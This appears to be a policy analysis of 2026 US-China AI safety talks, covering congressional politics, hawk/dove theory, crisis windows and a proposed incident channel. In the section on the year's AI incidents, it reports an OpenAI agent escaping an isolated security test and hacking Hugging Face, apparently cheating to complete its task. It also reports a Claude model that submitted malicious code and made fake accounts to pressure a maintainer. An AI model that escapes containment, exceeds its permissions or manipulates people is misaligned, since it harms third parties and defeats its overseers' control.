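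On 23 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models. The proposal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* includes human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification" of whatever the governments agree. The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), and compared the task to arms control with Moscow. They admitted they did not know how consistently China applies its own testing rules, and they did not want talks with Beijing to delay domestic safeguards.

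The terms the White House published two days later gave the House members part of what they had asked for and the senators little. There is no sign that either letter changed the outcome, since Bessent had been discussing the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The letters are better evidence of who might defend an agreement later. The seventeen senators made up a little over a third of the chamber's Democrats.

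Some of the Democrats who did not sign Van Hollen's letter were attacking Trump for helping China. On the day the letter was sent, Schumer told reporters that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," referring to chips. Elizabeth Warren, who had signed the letter, stood beside him. Strict chip controls are compatible with a safety agreement, and Sheehan's proposal to keep the two apart would suit Warren well. Democratic support for talks would therefore not extend to a deal that loosened the controls.

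Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, said that Trump was "giving away the store to China." He was talking about farm goods and rare earths, but an AI agreement that came out of the same summit as a bad trade deal could suffer from the association.

### What Republicans have said

The clearest Republican support for the summit came from Steve Daines of Montana, who often acts as a go-between with Beijing. In IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), he called it very important that the two presidents were working together constructively and described the relationship as "too big to fail." He said Bessent had discussed AI, among other subjects, with Chinese officials, then warned that China was ahead in putting AI to use and that the United States had to keep its lead in models. His remarks support Trump's diplomacy in general and are weak evidence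 of support for an AI agreement.

Republicans more often talk about China and AI as a contest. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jim Banks of Indiana told a Senate hearing in June that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI. In July, Cotton asked the Commerce Department to keep strict chip controls and forbid all government contractors to use Chinese models, which he said might contain hidden backdoors. He blamed Beijing's "aggressive AI diffusion strategy", according to *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (IANS, 2026). Cotton, Garbarino and Moolenaar did not attack the dialogue in these statements. They may see no conflict between the dialogue and competing with China, or they may not want to criticise a Republican president's summit, in which case their silence would end with Trump's term.

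Other Republicans worry about the technology itself. On the day Xi was at the White House, Todd Young of Indiana wrote to Rubio asking for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers about threats to the country. Young warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). Mike Rounds of South Dakota joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in asking the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). John Thune, the Republican leader, said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026).

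None of these senators was asking for an agreement with China. Hawley is the clearest example of why concern about AI shouldn't be mistaken for support for cooperation with China. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Yet Hawley would also make it a crime to do AI research with a Chinese laboratory. People who think AI is dangerous may conclude that Washington should talk to Beijing, or that it should keep Beijing as far from AI as possible.

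Concern about AI has not yet led to a law. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" that month before signing a voluntary accord with the largest companies.

### The November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 54 Senate seats and, on an early estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats.

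Advocates of regulation quickly took the election result as support for their position. Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails. Steinhauser told Giella (2026), for *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, that 81 percent of voters in his group's poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. His group campaigns for AI safety, and voters can say they want such candidates without giving anything up. Mesa's account, in which voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran, is more convincing. Most of the strategists Mesa interviewed read the result as a rejection of Trump. Support for rules at home is also weak evidence of how people would view a bargain with Xi.

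The new majority's plans are also mostly domestic. In Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, Democrats listed plans on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. Trump opposes mandatory rules and had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Democrats could respond by attaching AI provisions to bills that must pass every year, as Wolf did successfully.

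The elections matter more for the committees. By custom, the senior minority member becomes chair when the majority changes. Meeks would then chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where Bera and Jacobs are the senior Democrats on two subcommittees. In the Senate, Cantwell would chair Commerce and Warren would chair Banking, which oversees export controls. All five signed one of the letters. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China that Moolenaar now chairs, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards."

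These chairs can protect the dialogue from a hostile clause in a spending bill, but they can also investigate it. Trump's dealings with Nvidia and Xi are an obvious subject for hearings, and a committee investigating favours to a chip company could end up damaging the incident channel, much as an inquiry into satellites damaged the laboratory exchanges.

If every Democrat voted in favour, supporters of an agreement would need the following help from Republicans.

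| Aim | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a treaty | 67 senators | 13 senators |
| Pass a law that the president will sign | 60 senators and 218 representatives | 6 senators |
| Pass a law over a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 13 senators and about 35 representatives |
| Sustain a president's veto of a disapproval resolution | 34 senators or 146 representatives | None |

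Exactly thirteen Republicans voted for New START, but the Senate was less divided then, and the vote followed an $85 billion promise. Not every Democrat would vote in favour either. Schumer, who expects to lead the new majority, was one of four Senate Democrats who opposed the Iran deal, even though a president of his own party had made it.

### Where the two parties could agree

Neither a treaty nor a binding limit on development has a coalition behind it. The senators who raised the idea of a mutual pause were all Democrats, and Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins." Selling China more chips in exchange for safety measures is even less promising. Schumer, a Democrat, and Cotton, a Republican, both want tighter controls on chip exports, so an administration that tried it would unite the parties against the agreement.

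The best prospect is a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the American government. Steinhauser's group is already lobbying for an AI Incident Reporting Act. Young, Rounds and Thune have all asked for protection against the kind of threat such reports would reveal, and China hawks can vote for the law because it gives Beijing nothing. The law would also give the government warnings to pass on through the incident channel. If a president abandoned the channel, companies would still have to report, so a successor could quickly reopen it. The main obstacle is Trump's opposition to mandatory rules, though he might accept a short reporting requirement in a defence bill he wants to sign.

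Chip tracking has an even broader majority, for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Cotton wants to catch smugglers, but his bill would also let engineers test tracking before any agreement depends on it. Supporters of an agreement should therefore want the bill to pass, at least if it leaves room for a method that China could accept on its own chips. Beijing has objected to this group of bills as a threat to trade, and a tracker designed by American officials alone would not reassure it.

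Support for the channel itself is thinner. A handful of Republicans would probably tolerate it under Trump, and the Democrats who wrote the letters would find it awkward to abandon something they had asked for. The risk is that if a Democrat becomes president in January 2029, Republicans who kept quiet for Trump's sake will be free to object. The Iran deal, which no Republican voted for, did not survive the next change of party in the White House. An observer group would be an easy way to give some Republicans a stake in the channel before 2029. Young and Rounds would be good candidates, and the group should include at least one senator who thinks the channel is a mistake.

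## Whether a hawkish or a dovish leader makes the offer

Republicans who tolerate the incident channel for Trump's sake might well attack the same channel under a Democrat. Politicians have long treated hawks, who are known for a hard line towards rivals, differently from doves, who are known for favouring conciliation. The standard example is Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972. Nixon had built his career on fighting communism, so few Americans suspected him of being soft on Mao Zedong. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that a hawk can make peace with a rival with less political damage than a dove.

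### Why voters believe a hawk

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) reviews the usual explanation, which is that a president knows more about the rival than voters do. When a dove proposes cooperation, voters can't tell whether the facts favour it or the dove simply likes cooperating. A hawk doesn't like conciliation, so a hawk's proposal suggests that the facts favour it.

For example, suppose voters think there is a 50 percent chance that the rival would keep an agreement, and will support one only if they become at least 75 percent sure it would.

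| Leader | Chance of an offer if the rival is reliable | Chance of an offer if the rival is unreliable | Voters' confidence after an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| Moderate hawk | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Extreme hawk | 5% | 0% | 100% |

The moderate hawk's 92 percent is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05). Voters reject the dove's offer even when the rival is reliable, because the dove would probably have made the same offer to an unreliable one. They would believe the extreme hawk completely, but the extreme hawk hardly ever makes an offer. With a reliable rival, the moderate hawk wins an agreement 60 percent of the time, far more often than the other two.

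Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, also concluded that a moderate hawk may be best placed to start cooperation that lasts. In Schultz's model, two states that distrust each other have two periods to learn whether they can cooperate, and the leader who takes the risk must consider the voters. Trying diplomacy moves a hawkish party towards the political centre, while a dovish party has a reason to look tough. A moderate hawk is willing to try cooperation, and a more dovish party that then wins power has little reason to end it.

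Nixon began the opening to China but resigned in 1974, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established full diplomatic relations with Beijing in January 1979.

### What the survey experiments found

Historical evidence for the rule is mixed, partly because there is little record of hawks who could have made peace but chose not to. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, therefore ran a series of survey experiments comparing reactions to hawks and doves who sought better relations with an enemy. In such experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, so that any difference in their opinions comes from the detail that varies.

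Hawks had an advantage. Respondents were more confident in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a hawk who made a peace offer as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed, so a hawk whose offer fails still has some protection at home.

The leaders in these stories were hypothetical, and the researchers told respondents what type of leader they were judging. Real voters have to work that out while politicians argue about it, and they may not think in terms of hawks and doves at all. In YouGov's *Foreign Policy Hawks and Doves* (2023), half of 1,000 American adults were not sure which they were. People who are unsure about themselves can still recognise a hawkish president, but the result is a reason to expect a weaker effect outside an experiment.

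Voters also pay little attention to most agreements. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, 83 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it. An AI incident channel is even more obscure, so a president's reputation probably matters more to senators than to the public.

### What a dove has to pay

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that dovish presidents can get the Senate to approve arms agreements, but must concede more in return. They write that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in 1968, "but his ticket would have been more expensive."

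Most senators are not weapons specialists and follow a colleague who is. That colleague is often more hawkish than the rest and can ask a dovish president for something in return for an endorsement, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. In the model, the endorsement persuades other senators even though they know the president made concessions to get it. An informed hawk would demand much more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one, and the other senators can see how much the president conceded.

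Nixon gave up little at home to secure SALT I, his 1972 agreements with Moscow. He promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway." Nixon told an aide, Alexander Haig, to reassure conservatives that "the President is not being taken in." Haig expected trouble from the Republican right but thought it had "nowhere else to go."

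Carter had a much harder time with SALT II in 1979. He needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, later of the Nunn-Lugar programme. Nunn and two colleagues wanted defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. On 12 December Carter announced about 4 percent. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan later that month, and after that no spending increase would have been enough to save the treaty. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved it in August. Nobody can test that, but it suggests that the time a dove spends bargaining can also put an agreement at risk.

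A later pair of treaties with Russia looks similar. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 relied on inspections left over from an older agreement, and Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered," but the Senate approved it unanimously. New START made comparable cuts and had its own inspections, yet Obama needed his $85 billion promise to get it through. Senator Jeff Sessions voiced the suspicion the theory predicts, arguing that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator.

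Two pairs of treaties are not much evidence, and the circumstances differed. Russia had invaded Georgia between the second pair, for instance, and Republicans in 2010 had partisan reasons to deny Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that outside observers can't distinguish partisanship from sincere hawkishness. Of the 15 major agreements since 1945 that they list, the Senate eventually approved all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats, but with so few cases that difference is not statistically significant.

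None of this research concerns AI, and an AI agreement could require more concessions at home than an arms control treaty. Few interest groups lobby on nuclear treaties, so a president can concentrate on one or two senators. Kreps and colleagues expect this method to work less well where many organised interests are involved, as in trade. AI companies lobby heavily, so a president who had won over a senator like Nunn might still have to satisfy Nvidia.

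### The leader on the other side

Mattes and Weeks, and Kreps and colleagues, study the domestic politics of one country. Goldfien also considers the rival's politics and argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. A dove in an autocracy does not have to convince voters, so is free to seek peace and is more eager than a hawk to do it. Goldfien examines Ronald Reagan's rapprochement with Mikhail Gorbachev and that of Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. In both, an elected hawk dealt with an autocratic dove. Both sides preferred this pairing, because the autocrats wanted partners who could deliver on an agreement and the elected leaders wanted partners who were eager to reach one.

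Xi has the freedom that Gorbachev had, but he is less clearly a dove. He spoke warmly of cooperation on AI in September, but his government had earlier broken off the maritime talks over Taiwan. American sceptics would say that a leader who wants looser chip controls has good reason to sound conciliatory. If they are right, the 2026 talks lack a dovish rival leader, which was half of what made Goldfien's two cases work.

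### Trump's mixed position

On 24 September 2026, hours before he received Xi, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is." He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). The Business Times took the post as a sign that he would stick to his long-standing opposition to guardrails. Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

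Yet that same week, Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed the incident channel. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Oval Office meeting added to the mismatch. According to that account, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Trump said that the two countries "should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI." The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning, but Beijing's version is plausible because the White House's list of summit terms included the dialogue and the channel. By November Trump was objecting only to rules that would put the United States behind, and no longer to guardrails as such.

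A president can want an incident channel and still want AI left as it is, because the channel limits nobody's research. A hawk could even defend the channel as a way to avoid stricter rules, since it addresses the danger of a misunderstanding without slowing any American company, though Trump has not made that argument.

Trump's silence weakens the comparison with Nixon. Nixon also began in secret, sending Kissinger to Beijing in July 1971, but within days he announced the result on television, and he made his own visit a centrepiece of his presidency. A hawk's support reassures people only if they hear it. Someone who trusted Trump on China and read his post on 24 September would have concluded that nothing needed to be done.

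It is also doubtful that Trump counts as a hawk for this purpose. He firmly opposes limits on AI, but he has let Nvidia sell chips to China, and leading Democrats accuse him of giving too much away. The theory requires a leader who would turn down a bad deal. Voters who think Trump would sign almost anything for a successful summit would learn no more from his support than from a dove's.

### Protected but undefended

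For the moment, Trump's position probably does protect the talks. A Republican who attacked them would be attacking Trump and, like the conservatives of 1972, would have no alternative leader to support. Critics on either side also find it harder to accuse him of accepting foreign control of AI because he keeps denouncing it.

The protection would be much less useful if something went wrong, such as China using the channel to send a false warning or a newspaper reporting that an American official had revealed too much about a model. Someone would then have to explain why the channel was still worth having. Bessent has done this in speeches, but he has no voters of his own and Trump can dismiss him. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for sharing incident reports at the UN Security Council on 23 September. They would make awkward defenders, because Trump has called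 warnings about AI a hoax and smaller companies suspect that the largest ones want rules only they can afford to follow.

Officials and experts may not speak up either. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. The professionals' views varied more than the idea of a Washington consensus suggests, but many described "hawkflation," a tendency for people to sound tougher than they otherwise would. About a quarter of those surveyed mentioned professional pressure. The study predates the 2026 talks, and respondents may have exaggerated the pressure they face. Still, an official who privately thinks the channel is sensible has little reason to defend it in public when the president has not.

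A low profile can help, as it did for the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but that agreement also had naval officers whose job was to keep it going. The AI channel has no known staff. Until it has some, it depends on Bessent's interest and on Trump not changing his mind. That dependence looks like a bigger danger than an attack in Congress.

### Under the next president

A Republican successor would not automatically inherit Trump's protection from attacks by the right. Gerald Ford took over Nixon's policy of easing tensions with Moscow, known as détente, and the talks on SALT II, but conservatives who had given Nixon the benefit of the doubt did not give it to Ford. Ronald Reagan challenged him for the 1976 Republican nomination and attacked the policy from the right. That March, Ford announced that he would stop using the word "détente," and he left office with the treaty unfinished.

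Candidates for the Republican nomination in 2028 will have the same incentive to sound tougher than their rivals. One could quote Trump's September post as proof that even he saw no need for an agreement. But if a Republican with a firmer record on China kept the channel open, that would be a better endorsement of it than Trump's.

A Democratic president would have to make concessions to hawks in return for their support. If the channel stayed informal, no vote would force those concessions, and Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to push Democrats towards agreements that avoid the Senate. But the president would still want a few Republican hawks to stay quiet. Tighter chip controls would be an obvious and easy concession, since many Democrats want them anyway, much as Nixon wanted his submarine. However, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so a concession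 that satisfied the Senate could end the talks with Beijing. Moscow, by contrast, does not seem to have objected to the military spending that Carter and Obama promised. More money for military AI might provoke China less directly than tighter chip controls, but it would speed up the competition that makes incidents likely.

A Democrat might at least get better terms from China. Joe Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (2014) that a rival has reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because refusing might help the hawks win office. The argument applies only if Chinese leaders think a concession on AI could affect an American election, which seems unlikely for something as little noticed as an incident channel.

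The channel's supporters would gain more if Trump said publicly, while still in office, what Beijing says he told Xi. Republicans could still turn against the channel in 2029, but they would find it harder to dismiss as a Democratic idea.

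## Crises as openings for agreement

Even a president who prefers to say little about AI may have to act after a frightening event. Some supporters of cooperation are counting on an accident or an attack to open a crisis window, a short period in which measures that were politically impossible can pass. There is some historical support for that hope, but crises have also ended many talks between rivals.

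### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of such moments comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon describes three largely separate "streams". In the problem stream, people decide which problems deserve government attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and changes of personnel. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, which happens when a problem has people's attention, a workable proposal exists and leaders have a reason to adopt it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in their survey of research on the theory that Kingdon thought this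 opportunity was often brief.

Specialists usually need to have the proposal ready before the crisis, because attention moves on faster than anyone can design a policy. Commons Library, a website for campaigners, says the opportunity for agreement can end because people think the problem is fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Supporters of an agreement have real control only over the last of these.

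Kingdon was writing about domestic policy, but an agreement with a rival needs an open window in two capitals at once. Suppose each government is ready to act in one month out of ten, independently of the other. Both will then be ready in about one month out of a hundred, or roughly once in eight years. A shared scare improves those odds because it makes both governments ready to act at the same time.

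Policy windows are much easier to recognise afterwards. Brundage and Werner argued in *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025) that a window was already open for an AI deal with China. They thought Trump's liking for deals might help, and they wanted to act before Beijing fully mobilised its industry for AI. No crisis had occurred, and the two countries were in a trade war. The governments took another 17 months to agree on even an incident channel. Brundage and Werner may have been right about Trump, but a window that stays open for 17 months isn't much like the brief ones Kingdon described. Anyone who wants an agreement also has a reason to believe that a window is open.

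### Cuba in 1962 and Chernobyl in 1986

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders had trouble reaching each other. One letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to arrive and be decoded in Washington. The Soviet embassy there sent telegrams home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Radio Moscow to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, the hotline, which began working on 30 August. It used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech through an interpreter.

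The idea for the hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling had recommended something similar, the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had campaigned for it since 1960, and the US and Soviet governments had both included faster communications in their sweeping 1962 disarmament plans. After the crisis, negotiators took up that one proposal without the rest of the plans.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty came out of talks on ending nuclear tests that had begun in 1958 and stalled over inspections. On 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered a draft that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries had trouble telling a small explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union turned it down. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow used that draft to finish a treaty in ten days, and in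 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. To reassure the military, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests.

The Cuban missile crisis was only one cause of the 1963 test ban treaty. Parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk, Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and Kennedy had announced his own pause in testing that June. Cuba is also an awkward example of a common danger, because most Americans blamed Moscow for putting the missiles there. But both leaders feared losing control. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed over Siberia by mistake.

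The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. It took effect a month later. Experts drafted it in less than four weeks, largely because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in January 1985, after work that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Governments had been content to leave those guidelines voluntary, but because of Chernobyl they agreed to make them binding.

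The convention gave no country a technical advantage, so opponents had little to attack. But it lets the country where an accident occurs decide whether the danger is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists later traced, with fair confidence, to the southern Urals. Russia denied having had an accident. The levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to report anything, but a government could use the same discretion to stay silent about an AI incident.

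Both cases come from a biased sample, because people remember the crises that led to treaties. American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin checkpoint in October 1961, but no agreement of this kind followed.

### Crises that ended talks

Kimmel, the former diplomat who polled American negotiators, warns that political crises have ended many dialogues with China. Most of those crises were unrelated to the subject of the talks.

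| Crisis | What stopped | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops enter Afghanistan, December 1979 | Senate consideration of SALT II | Both countries kept roughly to its limits until 1986 |
| American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | Military exchanges and arms control talks with China | Military contacts resumed in 2000 |
| A US Navy EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide, April 2001 | Most American military contacts with China | Formal defence talks resumed in late 2002 |
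| Pelosi visits Taiwan, August 2022 | Talks on military matters, climate, crime and drugs | Climate talks resumed that November, the main military talks in 2024 |
| A Chinese balloon crosses the United States, February 2023 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing | Blinken went in June |

An earlier scare had already delayed SALT II. On 30 August 1979, Senator Frank Church, who supported the treaty but faced a hard election in Idaho, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Church said that the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade stayed. Within weeks officials established that Soviet troops had been there since the missile crisis of 1962, but by then the Senate had lost much of September for work on the treaty.

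The same problem of establishing facts arose after the embassy bombing in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had bombed the embassy by mistake, using bad targeting data, but few people in China believed this. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call from him for almost a week. After the 2001 collision, which killed the Chinese pilot, each government blamed the other's aircraft, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

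In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach China's defence minister on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described China's one-page statement as light on details.

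In the crises that made agreement possible, both governments feared the same outcome. In the others, one government believed the other had injured or insulted it, and cancelling talks let it show anger without using force or giving up much. An AI channel would be easy to cancel in a dispute over Taiwan, even if everyone at the meetings found it useful. Congress would then have a new argument against the channel, because the other side would have stopped answering.

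### The AI incidents of 2026

The most public AI incident of the year came to light in mid-July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not name the source. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agent was its own, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agent had escaped during a security test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*, adds that OpenAI did not at first realise the attack had happened.

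That same month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with some safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

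| 2026 | AI incident | Diplomatic step |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Trump and Xi agree to hold an AI dialogue |
| June | An OpenAI model enters nonpublic parts of an Australian health service | |
| July | The Hugging Face attack; the British test | |
| 20 September | | Washington proposes incident alerts |
| 25–26 September | | Both governments announce the channel |
| October | The British institute publishes its investigation | |
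| 19 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 5 December | The cryptography announcement | |
| Mid-December | | Trump and Xi due to meet in Miami |

The July incidents cannot explain the dialogue, which the presidents had agreed on in May, but they could have influenced the channel, which Washington proposed two months after OpenAI's disclosure. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the best evidence for this, a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. It said American officials planned to talk to China about AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That agenda resembles the summer's news. Still, Bessent had been talking since May about keeping powerful models away from criminals, and cyberattacks were an obvious subject even without the Hugging Face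 incident.

The state visit may also explain the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) begins by placing the announcement after weeks of growing calls for AI regulation, but the announcement also came at the end of the visit, when officials need something to show. Kimmel had suggested before the summit that either government might want an AI item to fill out an otherwise contentious list of results. A channel that requires almost nothing of either government suits that purpose. The incidents probably affected what the channel is supposed to cover more than whether the governments would agree to something.

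### Do incidents change minds?

Research on AI incidents provides little evidence yet on whether crises make agreement easier. Researchers could run survey experiments like those on hawks and doves, varying whether the model that caused an accident was American or Chinese. For now, older disasters provide better evidence.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that a disaster is more likely to change policy if an organised group already has proposals. Scientists and engineers had such proposals for earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. Accidents at nuclear plants mainly produced more argument, because both sides were already entrenched. An oil spill, by contrast, helped Congress reach agreement after it had failed for well over a decade to settle who should pay for spills. The tanker Exxon Valdez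 ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and in August 1990 both houses passed a law without a single vote against it.

American politicians responded differently to the AI incidents. On 31 July, ten days after the American company OpenAI disclosed that its agent had hacked another company, Senator Cotton warned the Commerce Department about Chinese models. The disclosure evidently had not changed his focus. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, instead saw an interest shared with China. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

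Both men seem to have fitted the year's events to views they already held about China. Congress passed no AI safety law after the July disclosures. Supporters of an agreement now have better examples to cite, but so far the incidents have not noticeably changed who supports one. A disaster that killed people might change support more, but it would also make arguments over blame far more heated.

### Who would get the blame

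The Hugging Face attack was politically mild. The developer and the victim were both American companies, nobody died, and OpenAI accepted responsibility. But for several days the public knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack and did not know whose system it was. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might have had to choose a response during those days. They would have had good reason to suspect the American government, and if Washington had truthfully said it knew nothing, they would have struggled to believe it.

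Other cases would take longer to resolve than OpenAI's, because OpenAI could examine its own records once it knew where to look. If someone downloaded a Chinese model and used it in an attack from rented machines in a third country, investigators could learn almost nothing about the attacker from the model's origin. An American politician could still truthfully say that a Chinese model had attacked an American power grid, and most voters would hear an accusation against China. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) carried a headline saying that each country sees the other as the problem, so people in both countries may be ready to believe the worst about the other.

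Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to defend the company during the July attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used a Chinese open model instead, as Roytburg reports. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his experience complicates the view that Chinese models are only a threat.

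People also disagree about what went wrong. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) described an agent that ran amok. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said "It's not gone rogue" and argued that the agent had cheated to do what its testers asked. Woodward's description fits the known facts better, though an agent that breaks into another company to pass a test is dangerous under either description. The choice of words affects which remedy people favor. Someone who blames a careless company will want stricter rules or a lawsuit, while someone who blames a technology that no developer fully controls has more reason to support talks with China.

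### What to draft before the next incident

Since the channel still has no public definition of an incident, a useful draft would start with a short list of events that always require a warning, such as a model attacking the other country's systems without permission from the model's operators. Named examples would leave a reluctant government less room to stay silent than the Chernobyl convention's single general test of seriousness.

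The draft should also include a first message that officials can send before they know the cause of an incident. It would state what happened, when, which systems it affected and what the sender does not yet know. Both governments could agree beforehand that such a warning is not an admission of fault. An official who wanted to report an embarrassing accident could then point to that agreement to reassure a nervous superior, though the temptation to hide the accident would remain.

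A crisis line also works only if the other side answers. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, so a reply was routine. The American proposal for a voluntary AI channel likewise recommends regular use between emergencies. The two governments could promise to keep the AI line open when they suspend other talks. China might break that promise in a dispute over Taiwan, but it would be less tempted to cut a line that technical staff use every day than to cancel a ministers' meeting in protest.

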